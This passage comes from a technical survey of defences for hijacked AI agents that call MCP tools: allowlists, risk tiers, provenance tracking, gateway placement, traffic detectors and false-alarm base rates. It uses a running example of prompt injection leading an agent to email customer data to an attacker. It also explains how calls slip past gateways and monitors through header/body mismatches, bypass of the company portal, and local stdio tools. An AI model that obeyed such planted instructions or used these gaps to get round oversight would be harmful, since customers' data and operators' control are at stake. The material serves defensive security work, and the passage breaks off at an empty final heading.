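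The change makes several of the shop's six pattern rules unnecessary:

| Rule | After the change |
|---|---|
| Union and Write | Unnecessary, because no argument contains SQL |
| File | Unnecessary for `query_orders`, still useful for `url` |
| Key | Unnecessary for `query_orders`, still useful for `url` and `body` |
| Address | Still useful for `url` |
| Length | Still useful for `body` |

The shop might still keep the Union rule as an alarm that runs before the schema check, because the rule would no longer match harmless queries.

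The theft now fails at its second step because the agent cannot request 500 customers' addresses. But it also cannot search for a drop-leaf table or combine current and archived orders until a developer writes a tool for each task.

### Listing tools, values and destinations

An allowlist specifies which tools an agent may call, and it can also restrict their arguments and destinations. The shop might permit `read_page` only for the courier's website and `send_email` only for the address on the ticket. A fixed list suits an agent with one job, but for a more general agent, a model can write a new list for each task, as in ClawGuard.

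Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of each part of such a list. Before the agent reads any outside content, GPT-5.2 reads the user's request and the tool catalogue, then writes a plan that lists the tools needed, any argument values the request determines, and the order of the steps where it matters. Ordinary code then checks each call against the plan in about six microseconds.

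Shavit applied these checks to recorded AgentDojo runs of a GPT-4o agent from May 2024, covering 76 tasks. An attack counts as stopped if the checks flag its first harmful call, and a harmless task counts as flagged if they flag any of its calls.

| What the plan restricts | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks flagged | Harmless tasks flagged, with lookups exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.7% | None | None |
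| Tools | 9.6% | 16.2% | 8.8% |
| Tools and argument values | 4.3% | 32.9% | 25.4% |
| Tools, values and order | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.6% |

The list of tools provided most of the protection. It also flagged about one harmless task in six, mainly because the plan left out a tool the task needed.

The last column shows the results of exempting tools that only look up the user's own data, such as a calendar. This reduced false alarms without letting more attacks succeed, because an attacker still needs a later call to send the data somewhere. The tool that fetches web pages cannot safely be exempt, because the address it requests can carry data out. When Shavit exempted that tool too, attack success under the strictest plan rose from 2.0% to 5.8%. The shop could therefore exempt `query_orders` but not `read_page`.

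Shavit prefers the plan that restricts both tools and values, with lookups exempt, and reports that it blocks only 8.8% of harmless tasks. That figure excludes tasks in which an unexpected value sends a call for review, whereas the 4.3% attack rate counts calls sent for review as stopped. If the shop refused every flagged call, 25.4% would be the fairer figure for harmless tasks blocked. A reviewer could lower it somewhat. GPT-5.2 cleared 7 of 28 harmless flagged calls and none of the 226 harmful ones, taking about 3.6 seconds per call.

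Recorded runs also can't show whether a blocked agent would find another route to the attacker's goal or the user's. Shavit tried a live test with a GPT-5.2 agent, but it did not follow the planted instructions in any of the 20 runs, so the checks had no successful attacks to prevent. The table therefore describes protection for older agents that are more susceptible to such instructions.

### Risk tiers and WriteGuard

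A list of tools treats a lookup and a payment alike once both are on it. Risk tiers let a company apply stricter controls to the calls that could do more damage. Roe-Meschke and Johnson, in *WriteGuard*, describe the tiers that Cloudflare uses for its own agents:

| Tier | Examples |
|---|---|
| Read only | Search issues, read a proposed code change |
| Minimal impact | Add a reaction, mark a notification as read |
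| Contained write | Add a comment, update a field in a ticket |
| Critical | Merge code, deploy to production, delete records in bulk |

WriteGuard sits between the agent and the code that runs each tool. When an agent reads a proposed code change, WriteGuard lets the call through unaltered. When the agent comments on the change, WriteGuard adds a label showing that an agent wrote the comment and records the call in a central log. When the agent tries to merge the change, WriteGuard blocks the call and logs the attempt. At Cloudflare, merging usually starts a deployment, so the company leaves that decision to a person.

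The labels matter because Cloudflare's agents work with their users' permissions. Roe-Meschke and Johnson imagine an engineer, Joe, whose agents close thousands of tickets in an afternoon while he closes others by hand. The ticketing system records everything under Joe's name, and his colleagues need half an hour to find the agent at fault. With WriteGuard, they could search the log by session.

Cloudflare's internal portal connects 27 MCP servers, up from 13 in April, and all of them started out read-only. Cloudflare now offers customers a closed beta of WriteGuard, which uses a list of permitted write tools and denies everything else. The company has not published how many harmful or legitimate calls WriteGuard blocks.

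WriteGuard's tiers apply to a tool regardless of its arguments, which limits what they can prevent. A sample configuration in the article classifies sending email as a contained write and leaves it enabled. With that setting, WriteGuard would label the email containing 500 customers' addresses as an agent's work, log it and send it. The shop could stop that email without making an employee read every reply by requiring approval only when the recipient is not the customer on the ticket.

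Targeted rules of this kind can cause very little disruption. In *LivePI* (2026), adding seven rules to a filter's built-in ones reduced attack success to 0% in tests where the agent had access to email accounts, crypto wallets and firewall controls. On a separate set of 123 ordinary tasks, the block rate was 0.11%. This must be a percentage of individual calls, because a single blocked task would be 0.8% of the set. But the rules did not cover many of the tools used in those tasks, so broader rules could block much more.

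### Tracking where an argument came from

The customer's address and the attacker's are both valid, but the customer's came from the ticket and the attacker's came from a stranger's web page. Provenance tracking records the source of each value and keeps that record with the value as the agent uses it.

In the system that *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) describes, each value has a tag with its sources and a trust level. When the agent combines two values, the result keeps both sets of sources and the lower trust level:

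`trust(combined) = min(trust₁, trust₂)`

Suppose the shop gives its database a trust level of 3 and outside web pages a level of 1. If an email reports the order's status from the database and quotes the courier's web page, its body has trust min(3, 1) = 1. The system checks each argument against its own required level, so the shop could accept level 1 for `body` and require level 3 for `to`. The agent could then quote a web page to a customer, but text from a web page could not set the recipient. In the theft, the attacker's address has trust 1, so the gateway refuses the call.

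The model writes its arguments as new text, so the gateway first has to work out where each one came from. This is easy for an address copied from a page and much harder for a summary of three documents.

Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, combines provenance with simpler limits in a proxy called the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM). ARM begins with five fixed checks. It refuses a call if:

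- a text argument exceeds 10,000 characters
- a path leads to a protected file
- the agent has already called the same tool 100 times in the session
- an argument contains text in the format of a known credential
- the tool's schema has changed since its first use.

Next, ARM consults a graph of the session's tool calls, their results and the separate fields of those results, so a contact's name can have a different trust level from the email address beside it. ARM traces a proposed call back through the graph and refuses it if any data behind it falls below the required trust level. ARM also applies limits from the tool's schema, such as a maximum of 50 characters for an optional text field. The last layer is a capability token, a fixed record of what the session may do, which the agent cannot alter.

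ARM's graph also includes refused calls, because a refusal can reveal information. An agent that is refused access to a salary record may still learn from the refusal that the record exists and tell an outsider. ARM therefore links each refusal to the next call and blocks that call too.

Chinaei tested ARM against three attacks, and it blocked each in under a millisecond. A simpler version, which checked only whether a value had appeared earlier in the session, blocked none. But blocking each attack required a feature that the simpler version lacked. Chinaei also did not measure a false positive rate.

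That rate could be high. ARM applies the lowest trust level to the whole call, so by default it would refuse an email that quoted an untrusted web page, even to the right customer. The published algorithm also blocks the call after a refusal, which creates another refusal, so it would apparently keep blocking calls until the session ended.

### An allowlist against a language-model reviewer

Few studies compare a fixed list with a language model on the same attacks. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does so for coding agents that reach their models through an outside company's router. A dishonest router can insert tool calls that the model never wrote. For each way of tampering, the researchers inserted 400 malicious calls into each of three programming tasks, for a total of 1,200. Agents without added protection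 carried out all of them.

The allowlist checked the web domains and software packages named in each call. For comparison, four language models reviewed each call along with a brief description of the task and the agent's recent calls. The ranges show the lowest and highest results among these reviewers:

| What the router did | Attacks blocked by the allowlist | Attacks blocked by reviewers | Harmless share of the allowlist's blocks | Harmless share of reviewers' blocks |
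|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced the model's response | 34.9% | 49.9–64.4% | 35.5% | 9.0–41.0% |
| Added a call to the response | 44.1% | 40.3–51.1% | 29.7% | 13.9–49.2% |
| Also rewrote the explanation | 31.1% | 41.5–51.8% | 43.9% | 12.9–53.2% |
| Generated a new response | 30.8% | 39.1–50.8% | 43.8% | 14.3–51.7% |

The reviewers usually blocked more attacks than the allowlist, although the allowlist beat two of the four when the router only added a call. In two of the four conditions, more than half of the calls that Kimi-2.7 Code blocked were harmless, whereas the share for DeepSeek-V4-Flash never exceeded 14.3%.

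The last two columns show the share of blocked calls that were harmless. They are not false positive rates, because they leave out the harmless calls that got through. When the router replaced the response, the allowlist blocked 419 malicious calls and 231 harmless ones, so the harmless share was 231 of 650, or 35.5%.

The result reflects this particular allowlist more than allowlists in general. A quarter of the malicious calls planted faulty code in the user's project, which can be done without a new domain or package. A list that also restricted commands and files would have blocked more attacks, but probably more legitimate work too.

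### Permitted tools with the wrong arguments

Even if an agent can call only the tools it needs, an attacker can still misuse those tools. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) presents 90 test cases in which the attacker corrupts the user's own task. In one, an agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item. The platform's order record authorizes a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence cites a false policy that adds $175 for repairs. A misled agent correctly calls the refund tool but pays $1,074.99.

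With no defense, such attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time across five models. A defense that restricted tools by policy lowered the rate only to 15.4%, because the agent was using the expected tools and the harmful values emerged during the task. In *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) likewise attribute several failures of such defenses to loose control of arguments and gaps in policies.

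A gate that reads the database could stop the inflated refund by comparing the amount with the order record. But somebody has to think of that rule in advance, and it works only for values a program can check. In 38 of the 90 cases, the harm was in free text, such as a misleading sentence in an email. Neither an allowlist nor a limit on amounts would catch such a sentence.

### Tasks that nobody can list in advance

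Policies look better on AgentDojo than they would in some real jobs, because an agent can plan most AgentDojo tasks from the request alone. To pay a named bill, for example, it reads the file and sends the money. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. They wrote 60 tasks that all require such a change, for instance because a checkout page tells the agent to log in first. These tasks average 7.1 steps, and the agent has about 33 tools.

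These are the results for GPT-4o with no attack under way:

| Defense | How it limits the agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limits | 53.3% |
| Tool Filter | A model picks the tools before the agent starts | 8.3% |
| Progent | Policies restrict tools and arguments, with updates during the task | 6.7% |
| CaMeL | A model turns the request into a fixed program | 0.0% |

Tool Filter removed tools that seemed irrelevant at first but became necessary later. CaMeL could not adapt its program to what the agent found. Progent can revise its policies, but it had trouble assigning permissions across so many tools, and its mistakes accumulated until the agent could do almost nothing useful. Progent did better with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which solved 25.0% of the tasks with it and 51.7% without it.

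*AutoDojo* (2026) reports similar losses with two smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With Progent, both scored below 7% on the AgentDyn tasks, compared with 46.7% and 36.7% without a defense.

The shop's agent is closer to the AgentDojo case, since it has three tools and most tickets need the same few calls. A company could write the agent's policy by hand in an afternoon. A personal assistant that shops, books travel and manages files for its user is more like the AgentDyn case.

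### Harmless tasks that policies block

Policies also interfere with predictable work. Ji and colleagues ran several defenses on AgentDojo with no attacks and measured their false positive rates. The table includes Progent and IsolateGPT, which has one model plan the steps and separate models carry them out. The last column averages the rates for the four kinds of task, weighted by the number of tasks of each kind.

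| Defense | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | All 97 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, policies written by hand | 7.5% | 10.0% | 6.3% | 9.5% | 8.2% |
| Progent, policies written by a model | 0.0% | 10.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| IsolateGPT | 32.5% | 15.0% | 6.3% | 23.8% | 22.7% |

The handwritten policies stopped every attack on AgentDojo, whereas 2.7% of attacks succeeded against the model's policies. But the handwritten policies were stricter, and GPT-4o solved only 72.2% of the tasks with them, compared with 77.3% with the model's policies and 80.4% without a defense. The people who wrote the handwritten policies also knew the benchmark well, so a company that writes policies for tasks it has not seen may stop fewer attacks and find that its agent solves fewer tasks.

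At a rate of 8.2%, the gateway would interfere with 82 of every 1,000 harmless tickets at the shop. It could pass those to an employee or a language model, but that would bring back the judgment that fixed rules were supposed to replace. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that the rules are still worthwhile because they leave the person or model less to decide. If the agent tried to email the courier about a lost parcel, the gateway could show a reviewer only the proposed recipient and the matching entry in the shop's list of suppliers, without including any of the web page.

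## What a filter can see from where it sits

The shop's gateway can stop an email to a stranger only if the email passes through it. The same limit applies to pattern rules, language-model judges, session monitors and allowlists. What a filter can inspect depends on where it sits, how the agent reaches its tools, and whether the filter can decrypt the traffic.

### Three places to inspect a call

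A tool call starts as a decision inside the agent's client, crosses the network as a web request, and ends as a function call on the tool server. Gerstenhaber and Johnson compare what a filter can do at each point:

| Position | What it sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the client | The server, tool and arguments before encryption, including calls to local tools | Calls from every client without the filter |
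| On the network | Remote calls from any client, with the user and device, if it can decrypt them | Local tools, devices off the company's network, and traffic exempt from decryption |
| At the tool server | The authenticated caller and the parsed arguments, just before the tool runs | Calls to every other server |

In the theft from the shop, the client has the most evidence. It holds the customer's ticket, the attacker's web page and the proposed email, so a filter there could compare all three. A network gateway could collect the page and the email if both tools are remote, but it would have the ticket only if the agent had also fetched it through a tool. The email server receives an address and some text. It can check whether the address belongs to the customer only if the shop gives it access to the tickets.

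The client is also the hardest position to cover completely. A company would have to copy its rules into Claude Code, Cursor, VS Code and any other client its employees use, and an employee could still switch to a client that lacks those rules. Controls at the server, such as Cloudflare's WriteGuard, apply whichever client makes the call, but the shop can add them only to servers it runs, which excludes the currency converter's.

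Arcjet's *How do you secure an MCP server or AI agent tool calls?* argues for filtering at the server. Arcjet sells checks that run inside the tool's own code, where they also cover local tools, background jobs and direct API calls that never reach a gateway. Its claim that "there's no HTTP request to inspect" is true of local tools but not of remote ones, which MCP clients call with ordinary HTTP requests. But if Arcjet's service doesn't respond, a direct check lets the call through unless the developer writes code to refuse it. A local server may also have no record of which user is making the call, so it can't apply a limit per user.

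### Local tools and calls around the gateway

MCP clients can start a tool server on the same machine and exchange messages with it through its standard input and output. This method, called stdio, creates no network traffic for a gateway to inspect. If the tool then contacts a website, the gateway might see that connection, but not the tool call that caused it. Kernel monitoring could record the tool's actions on the machine.

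*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a vendor's survey of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. Some of those servers were missing from their companies' central inventories. The figure is a poor estimate for other employees, who have less use for MCP servers.

Network sensors also can't tell which program on a laptop opened a connection. Canale and Soulis therefore built Agent Detector, which looks for agents from inside a Windows machine. It checks which AI services each program contacts and whether the program also runs shell commands, and combines this with information from the installed software and configuration files. They tested it five times on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents, 3 other AI components and 9 harmless workloads. Some of the harmless workloads were "behavioral twins", which act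 like an agent but connect to a service unrelated to AI.

Two simpler rules based only on behavior flagged every twin. Agent Detector flagged none and found every agent in most of its runs, but it caught an intermittently running agent in only about one scan in three and missed agents inside WSL 2, the Linux environment that comes with Windows. It also finds agents rather than individual calls, so it can show a company which clients need a filter but cannot replace one.

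Remote calls can avoid the gateway too, and Gerstenhaber and Johnson separate two cases. In "shadow MCP", an employee connects an agent to a server that the company never approved. In "portal bypass", the server is approved, but the employee enters its direct address and so skips the company's access rules and logs. Cloudflare's firewall can block both with one rule:

`experimental.is_mcp == true and not traffic.onramp in ("mcp_portal")`

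A rule in Cloudflare's gateway blocks any request that Cloudflare recognizes as Model Context Protocol (MCP) traffic unless it came through the company's portal. But the rule covers only traffic that passes through the gateway and that the gateway can decrypt. To stop an employee from connecting directly from a personal laptop at home, the tool server itself has to refuse requests that don't come from the portal.

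### Recognizing MCP traffic

HTTPS encrypts a request's path, headers and body. Without decryption, a network sensor can observe only the addresses, the opening handshake, and the size and timing of the packets. To read more, a company routes traffic through a gateway and configures its devices to trust a certificate the company issues. The gateway decrypts each request, inspects it, re-encrypts it and sends it on.

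Even a decrypted MCP request used to be hard to recognize. Cloudflare first searched its logs for host names containing "mcp" and for common paths such as `/mcp` and `/sse`. MCP doesn't require any particular address, so the search missed servers at ordinary addresses such as `https://tools.example.com/api` and sometimes matched unrelated services.

The `MCP-Protocol-Version` header is a better sign of MCP traffic, and Cloudflare's current detector looks for it. A request that carries the header is almost certainly MCP, but some MCP requests lack it because versions of the protocol before June 2025 did not define it and later ones left it out of the first request on a connection.

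The July 2026 specification requires the version header on every request, along with the new headers for the method and the tool name. The support agent's database call might now begin like this:

```http
POST /shop HTTP/1.1
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: query_orders
```

*A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28* (Körbächer, 2026) describes a security team that wants to limit each customer organization to ten `execute_sql` calls a minute. Enforcing that limit used to require a gateway that could find the tool's name and the organization inside the request body, which many firewalls could not do. Now the gateway only has to count requests by the values of two headers. It still has to decrypt each request, because HTTPS encrypts the headers too.

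The second header in that rule comes from an optional feature. A developer can mark an argument in a tool's schema with `x-mcp-header`, and the client must then copy the argument's value into a header. If the `region` argument of a database tool is marked, the client adds a header such as `Mcp-Param-Region: us-west1`. A gateway could use that header to keep test systems away from a European database.

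The feature would not help the shop much. The recipient of `send_email` would be the most useful argument to copy, but under the Model Context Protocol's proposal for these headers, developers are not supposed to expose personal data in them, because proxies and logging systems along the way can read them. A long SQL query may not fit, since some web servers accept only 4 to 8 kilobytes of headers. The tool's developer also decides what to copy, so a gateway still has to read the body of calls to a supplier the shop doesn't trust.

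### When the headers and the body disagree

Two copies of a value can differ. Suppose the shop's gateway allows `read_page` and blocks `query_orders`. A malicious client could write `Mcp-Name: read_page` in the header and `query_orders` in the body. The gateway would check the header and forward the request, and the server would read the body and run the query.

Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* therefore requires any server that processes the body to compare the headers with the body. If they disagree, or a required header is missing, the server must refuse the request with HTTP status 400 and error code -32020. In the example, the gateway would still forward the request, but the server would not run the query.

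This protects the gateway only if the server makes the comparison, which servers that follow an older version of the protocol don't have to do. The specification advises gateways that enforce rules on headers to reject requests that state an older protocol version or none. Körbächer suggests instead sending such requests to a filter that reads the body, which would avoid cutting off clients that have not yet upgraded.

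Gateways also have to decode some headers before comparing them with a rule. Clients Base64-encode values that contain non-ASCII characters, so a rule that looks for "São Paulo" in the raw header will never match.

Finally, a call can be unsafe even if its header and body match. The proposal for the headers forbids proxies and servers from trusting the copied values in security decisions, because an attacker may have influenced the model that wrote them. For example, if a header names a customer organization, the server must check separately that the user is allowed to act for it.

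### Following a conversation without a session ID

Session monitors have to group the calls that belong together. In the Model Context Protocol, a server could issue a session identifier, which the client would return in the `Mcp-Session-Id` header, but the July 2026 version removed both sessions and the header (*Key Changes*, 2026).

Monitors lost less than it might seem when MCP dropped sessions, because sessions seldom matched conversations. Alexander (2026), whose proposal *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* removed them, reports that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop programs opened one at launch and used it for all conversations. ChatGPT had also stopped returning the session identifier on tool calls before the specification changed, according to a developer's complaint in the forum thread *ChatGPT does NOT echo back mcp-session-id anymore*.

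Some companies relied on the session identifier. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, first ran its MCP server without sessions but could not track which clients were making which calls. It then adopted session identifiers for its usage statistics.

Alexander recommends grouping log entries by the authenticated user or by an identifier that travels with each request. Grouping by user would work badly at the shop, because the support agent handles every ticket with the same account. While working on two tickets at once, the agent might read a web page for one and then query the database for the other. A monitor that groups by account would raise a false alarm, because `read_page` followed by `query_orders` is the pair that revealed the theft in the earlier example. The JSON-RPC `id` doesn't solve this, since a client may reuse a number once it has received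 the response.

Trace context is a better candidate. Engineers already use it to follow one request through many services, and Cole (2025), in *Document OpenTelemetry Trace Context Propagation Conventions*, sets out how MCP messages carry it. The client puts a value like this in the `_meta` block:

`"traceparent": "00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01"`

The long second part identifies the trace, and the third part identifies one step within it. If the shop's client starts a trace for each ticket, a monitor can group all the calls that share the second part. But clients don't have to send the value, and a monitor that reads only headers will miss it. The client also writes the value, so a compromised client could start a new trace halfway through an attack.

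The shop could instead add a `ticket_id` argument to its own three tools and have each server check the ID against the list of open tickets. Or it could avoid the problem entirely by collecting the conversation from the client, as Uber's sensor does.

The end of sessions does help filters that check tool descriptions. Previously, a server could change its list of tools between connections or reveal new tools after a particular call. Under the new specification, the list may vary by user and over time, but it must not vary by connection. A scanner that uses the agent's credentials should therefore receive the same descriptions as the agent, unless the server breaks the rules. Clients and gateways may also cache the list for a period the server sets. Körbächer warns that if a poisoned description gets into a shared cache, every client will receive it until that period ends.

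### Suricata and RITA on agent traffic

If ordinary network monitors could recognize a hijacked agent, companies would not need to build anything new. *When Agents Look Like Beacons* (Sohail, 2026) tested two of them, Suricata and RITA, on simulated MCP traffic. Suricata ran with all 44,236 active rules from Emerging Threats Open, a public collection. RITA looks for beacons, the regular connections that malware makes to its controller to fetch commands.

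Sohail wrote a program that produced eleven traffic profiles. One imitated a person browsing, one routine automated polling, and two malware beacons. The other seven imitated agents, including one that pauses between calls while a model runs and one that disguises itself as a browser. Each profile ran for 60 seconds, five times under each of three conditions, for a total of 165 runs. The conditions were encrypted traffic, traffic that a proxy decrypted, and traffic without encryption.

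Suricata raised alerts only on two unencrypted agent profiles, which averaged 0.25 alerts per run because Sohail's program had left out a standard header. (Alert counts from five runs can't average 0.25, so one run may be missing from that figure.) Its rules matched nothing else, even with full access to the text.

Sohail treats the lack of alerts from Suricata as a gap in coverage, and it probably is one, since public rules for known malware are unlikely to mention MCP. But the profiles differed in timing, size and headers, not in whether the calls did any harm, and harmless traffic should produce no alerts. Testing Suricata's recall would require tool calls that steal data or run an attacker's commands.

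The RITA result is weaker still. RITA gives each pair of machines a score from 0 to 1, and US government guidance treats 0.8 or more as a reason to act. All eleven profiles scored 0.0, including both kinds of simulated malware. Sohail explains that the malware runs produced fewer than 12 connection records each, and RITA outputs 0.0 when it has too few records to calculate a score. The result therefore doesn't show whether RITA can distinguish agents from malware. In a separate run with a recording of real malware, RITA gave a score of about 0.85.

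According to the paper's methods section, the fastest malware profile, which made ten requests a second, should produce about 600 measurements per run. One possible reason for the difference is that RITA counts connections, and a client can send many requests over one connection.

Sohail nevertheless considers the zeros for agents a real detection gap, on the grounds that their timing is too irregular for RITA. RITA judges regularity partly by Bowley skewness, which compares the quartiles of the gaps between connections:

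`skewness = (Q1 + Q3 − 2·Q2) / (Q3 − Q1)`

Evenly spread gaps give 0, and the maximum is 1. Sohail says the agent that waits for a model has high skewness, but the distribution in the paper gives only about 0.17. Another agent profile made its calls at regular intervals and also scored 0.0. The short runs more likely explain both. The test used synthetic traffic and a mock tool server, and a convincing one would record real agents and real malware for hours.

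*ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recorded 3,114 runs of real agents and tested 13 existing methods for analyzing encrypted traffic, using only the size, direction and timing of packets and similar details. The test set had 189 harmless runs and 20 malicious ones. All 13 methods were more than 90% accurate, but a program that called every run harmless would be too. Seven caught fewer than half of the malicious runs. One of the better methods, Deep Fingerprinting, caught 17 of the 20 and flagged only 2 of the harmless runs.

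Encrypted traffic reveals something about an agent's activity. But Deep Fingerprinting was tested on 20 attacks, so its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 97%. The training and test data also shared tasks, which inflated the scores of Zavrak's session monitors. In the malicious runs, the agents were assigned an attack, such as breaking into a practice website, whereas a hijacked support agent mostly does its usual work. A list of 500 addresses makes a larger response than the status of one order, but so does routine work such as the yearly stocktake, so response size alone doesn't identify an attack.

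### Attacks that a traffic filter cannot catch

Some attacks would get past even a gateway that could decrypt and read every remote MCP message. *MCP-DPT* sorts 49 attacks by the part of the system that can first stop them, and assigns only 4 to the network. The table gives the paper's count for each part, and the examples apply the paper's definitions to such a gateway.

| Where to stop the attack first | Attacks | Example in the traffic | Example outside the traffic |
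|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 9 | Planted instructions in a tool's result | False facts already in the agent's memory |
| The host application | 13 | A request for a forbidden file | A malicious server that adds itself to the programs that run at startup |
| The client software | 11 | A tool that asks for more data than it needs | Two tools that use the same slash command |
| The tool server | 6 | A forged claim that another tool must run first | Permissions that have drifted apart between client and server |
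| The registry of tools | 6 | A poisoned tool description | Malicious code behind an honest description |
| The network | 4 | False messages between agents | A message that an attacker alters after it passes the filter |

A gateway may still help against some of the other 45, despite the small number for the network. Prompt injection and tool poisoning are assigned to other layers, but both travel in messages that a gateway can read. The assignment means that another part of the system could act sooner or with better information. For example, the registry could refuse to list a tool with a poisoned description.

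The cases in the last column are harder for a gateway to catch, because the evidence is on a disk, in the agent's memory or in a supplier's code. To stop malicious code in the currency converter, for example, the shop would need a monitor on its own computer or a sandbox that kept the converter away from the shop's files.

*MCP-DPT* also reviews 13 defensive products and finds that few offer any protection at the network layer (one according to its text, three according to its table). None covers false messages between agents. The paper bases these ratings on what each product's design should allow it to stop, without running attacks against any of them.

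## False alarms and what they cost

A gateway that can read every call still has to distinguish attacks from an agent's ordinary work, which often looks similar. Coding agents run shell commands, and data agents send SQL. An agent that helps a security team copies attack strings into tickets and searches logs for them.

### Harmless traffic that triggers filters

A public set of Suricata rules for agents includes one that looks for "exec" in `tools/call` messages. It also matched `execute_query`, an ordinary database tool, so the developer disabled it. Fifteen other rules in the set are off by default for similar reasons. One detects interactive Python sessions, which are a core feature of the OpenClaw agent framework. Another fires whenever somebody installs a JavaScript package from the usual public source.

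In the forum thread *WAF blocking n8n MCP / REST API workflow updates with Code nodes*, a user of n8n, a program for building automated workflows, reports that Cloudflare's firewall blocked some updates sent through an MCP server. Updates with three or more blocks of JavaScript failed with the error "403 Forbidden", while those with one or two went through. The refused edits also went through when made in n8n's own web interface. A score that adds up over the whole request, as in the Core Rule Set (CRS), would explain why only the larger updates failed. But the thread has only the user's account, with no confirmation from Cloudflare or the hosting company.

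Trained classifiers make mistakes that are harder to predict. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 classifiers that look for prompt injection in tool results. Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task in two benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, with no attacker or language model involved, so the results were certain to be harmless. One classifier, PIGuard, gave the result "Password updated." an injection score of 1.00, the highest possible.

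The table shows six of the 15 classifiers at their default settings. A task counts as blocked if the classifier flags any of the task's results.

| Classifier | AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | τ-bench results flagged | τ-bench tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 97.9% | 93.1% | 99.6% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
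| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

A buyer who tested ProtectAI v2 only on ordinary prose would not have foreseen how many false alarms it raises on tool results. It flagged only 1.2% of business emails and 0.5% of web pages, but 30.1% of the AgentDojo results, which are short structured records. The classifiers that raised many false alarms on one agent benchmark mostly did so on the other as well. A company can therefore learn a lot about false alarms by running a classifier on its own tools' results, which requires no sample attacks and costs little.

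Filters that inspect the tools themselves have the same problem. *MalTool* (2026) reports that two scanners typically flagged from 30% to over 50% of harmless real-world agent tools. Two of its researchers examined 200 flagged tools by hand and found nothing explicitly malicious. Fixed policies also raise false alarms, and so do Falco's default rules, which flagged every harmless session in King and colleagues' study.

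### Ten attacks in 10,000 sessions

How much a false positive rate matters depends on how rare attacks are. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked this out in 2000 for a small computer network. If `p` is the share of items that belong to attacks, Bayes' theorem gives the precision of the alerts:

`precision = p × recall / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false positive rate)`

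Axelsson supposed that the network produced a million log records a day and suffered two break-ins, each affecting ten records. That makes `p` 0.00002. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real.

Now suppose the shop's agents handle 10,000 sessions a day and an attacker hijacks 10 of them. The 10 is an assumption. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, expect the real share to be small but describe it as unknown. Zavrak's best session detector had a recall of 0.927 and a false positive rate of 0.071. At the shop, it would produce:

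- True alerts: 10 × 0.927 = 9.27
- False alerts: 9,990 × 0.071 = 709.29
- Precision: 9.27 / (9.27 + 709.29) = 1.3%

The shop would get about 9 true alerts and 709 false ones a day. If an analyst needed five minutes to check each one, that would take about 60 hours.

For half the alerts to be true, the false positive rate would have to fall to 9.27 / 9,990, or about 0.09%, which is 1/76 of the detector's actual rate. Better recall would hardly help, because a detector that caught all ten attacks would still have a precision of 1.4%. Axelsson likewise concluded that an intrusion detection system is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognize attacks.

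The result depends heavily on the assumed number of attacks. Here is the same detector with other numbers:

| Attacked sessions, of 10,000 | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 710 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.3 | 709 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 93 | 703 | 11.7% |
| 1,000 | 927 | 639 | 59.2% |
| 8,626 | 7,996 | 98 | 98.8% |

The last row has the same share of attacks as Zavrak's main dataset, and other studies use similar mixtures. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors for agents. In test sets that mixed attacked and harmless samples, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, and none of the studies varied that share.

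*StepShield* (2026) calculates precision for a smaller share of rogue behavior, 8.1%, which it calls realistic. Its language-model judge caught 95.4% of rogue behavior with a false positive rate of 5.6%, which gives a precision of about 60%. Its pattern-based guard caught 86% with a false positive rate of 78%, so 91% of its alerts were false. At the shop's assumed share of 0.1%, even the judge's precision would be only 1.7%.

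A small test also cannot show that a detector's false positive rate is low enough. The guard in *AgentRedBench* (2026) raised no false alarms on 110 harmless tool reads, but the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate goes up to 2.7%, about 29 times the 0.09% the shop needs. To support the shop's rate with the same confidence, the guard would have to process about 3,200 harmless items without a false alarm.

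Filters that judge each call separately have more chances to make a mistake. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless calls, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 3% of tickets with three calls. The tasks in Uber's benchmark averaged 28.5 calls, so the same filter would flag about a quarter of them. Buyers therefore can't interpret a vendor's false positive rate without knowing whether it refers to calls, tool results or whole sessions.

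### Detectors outside the laboratory

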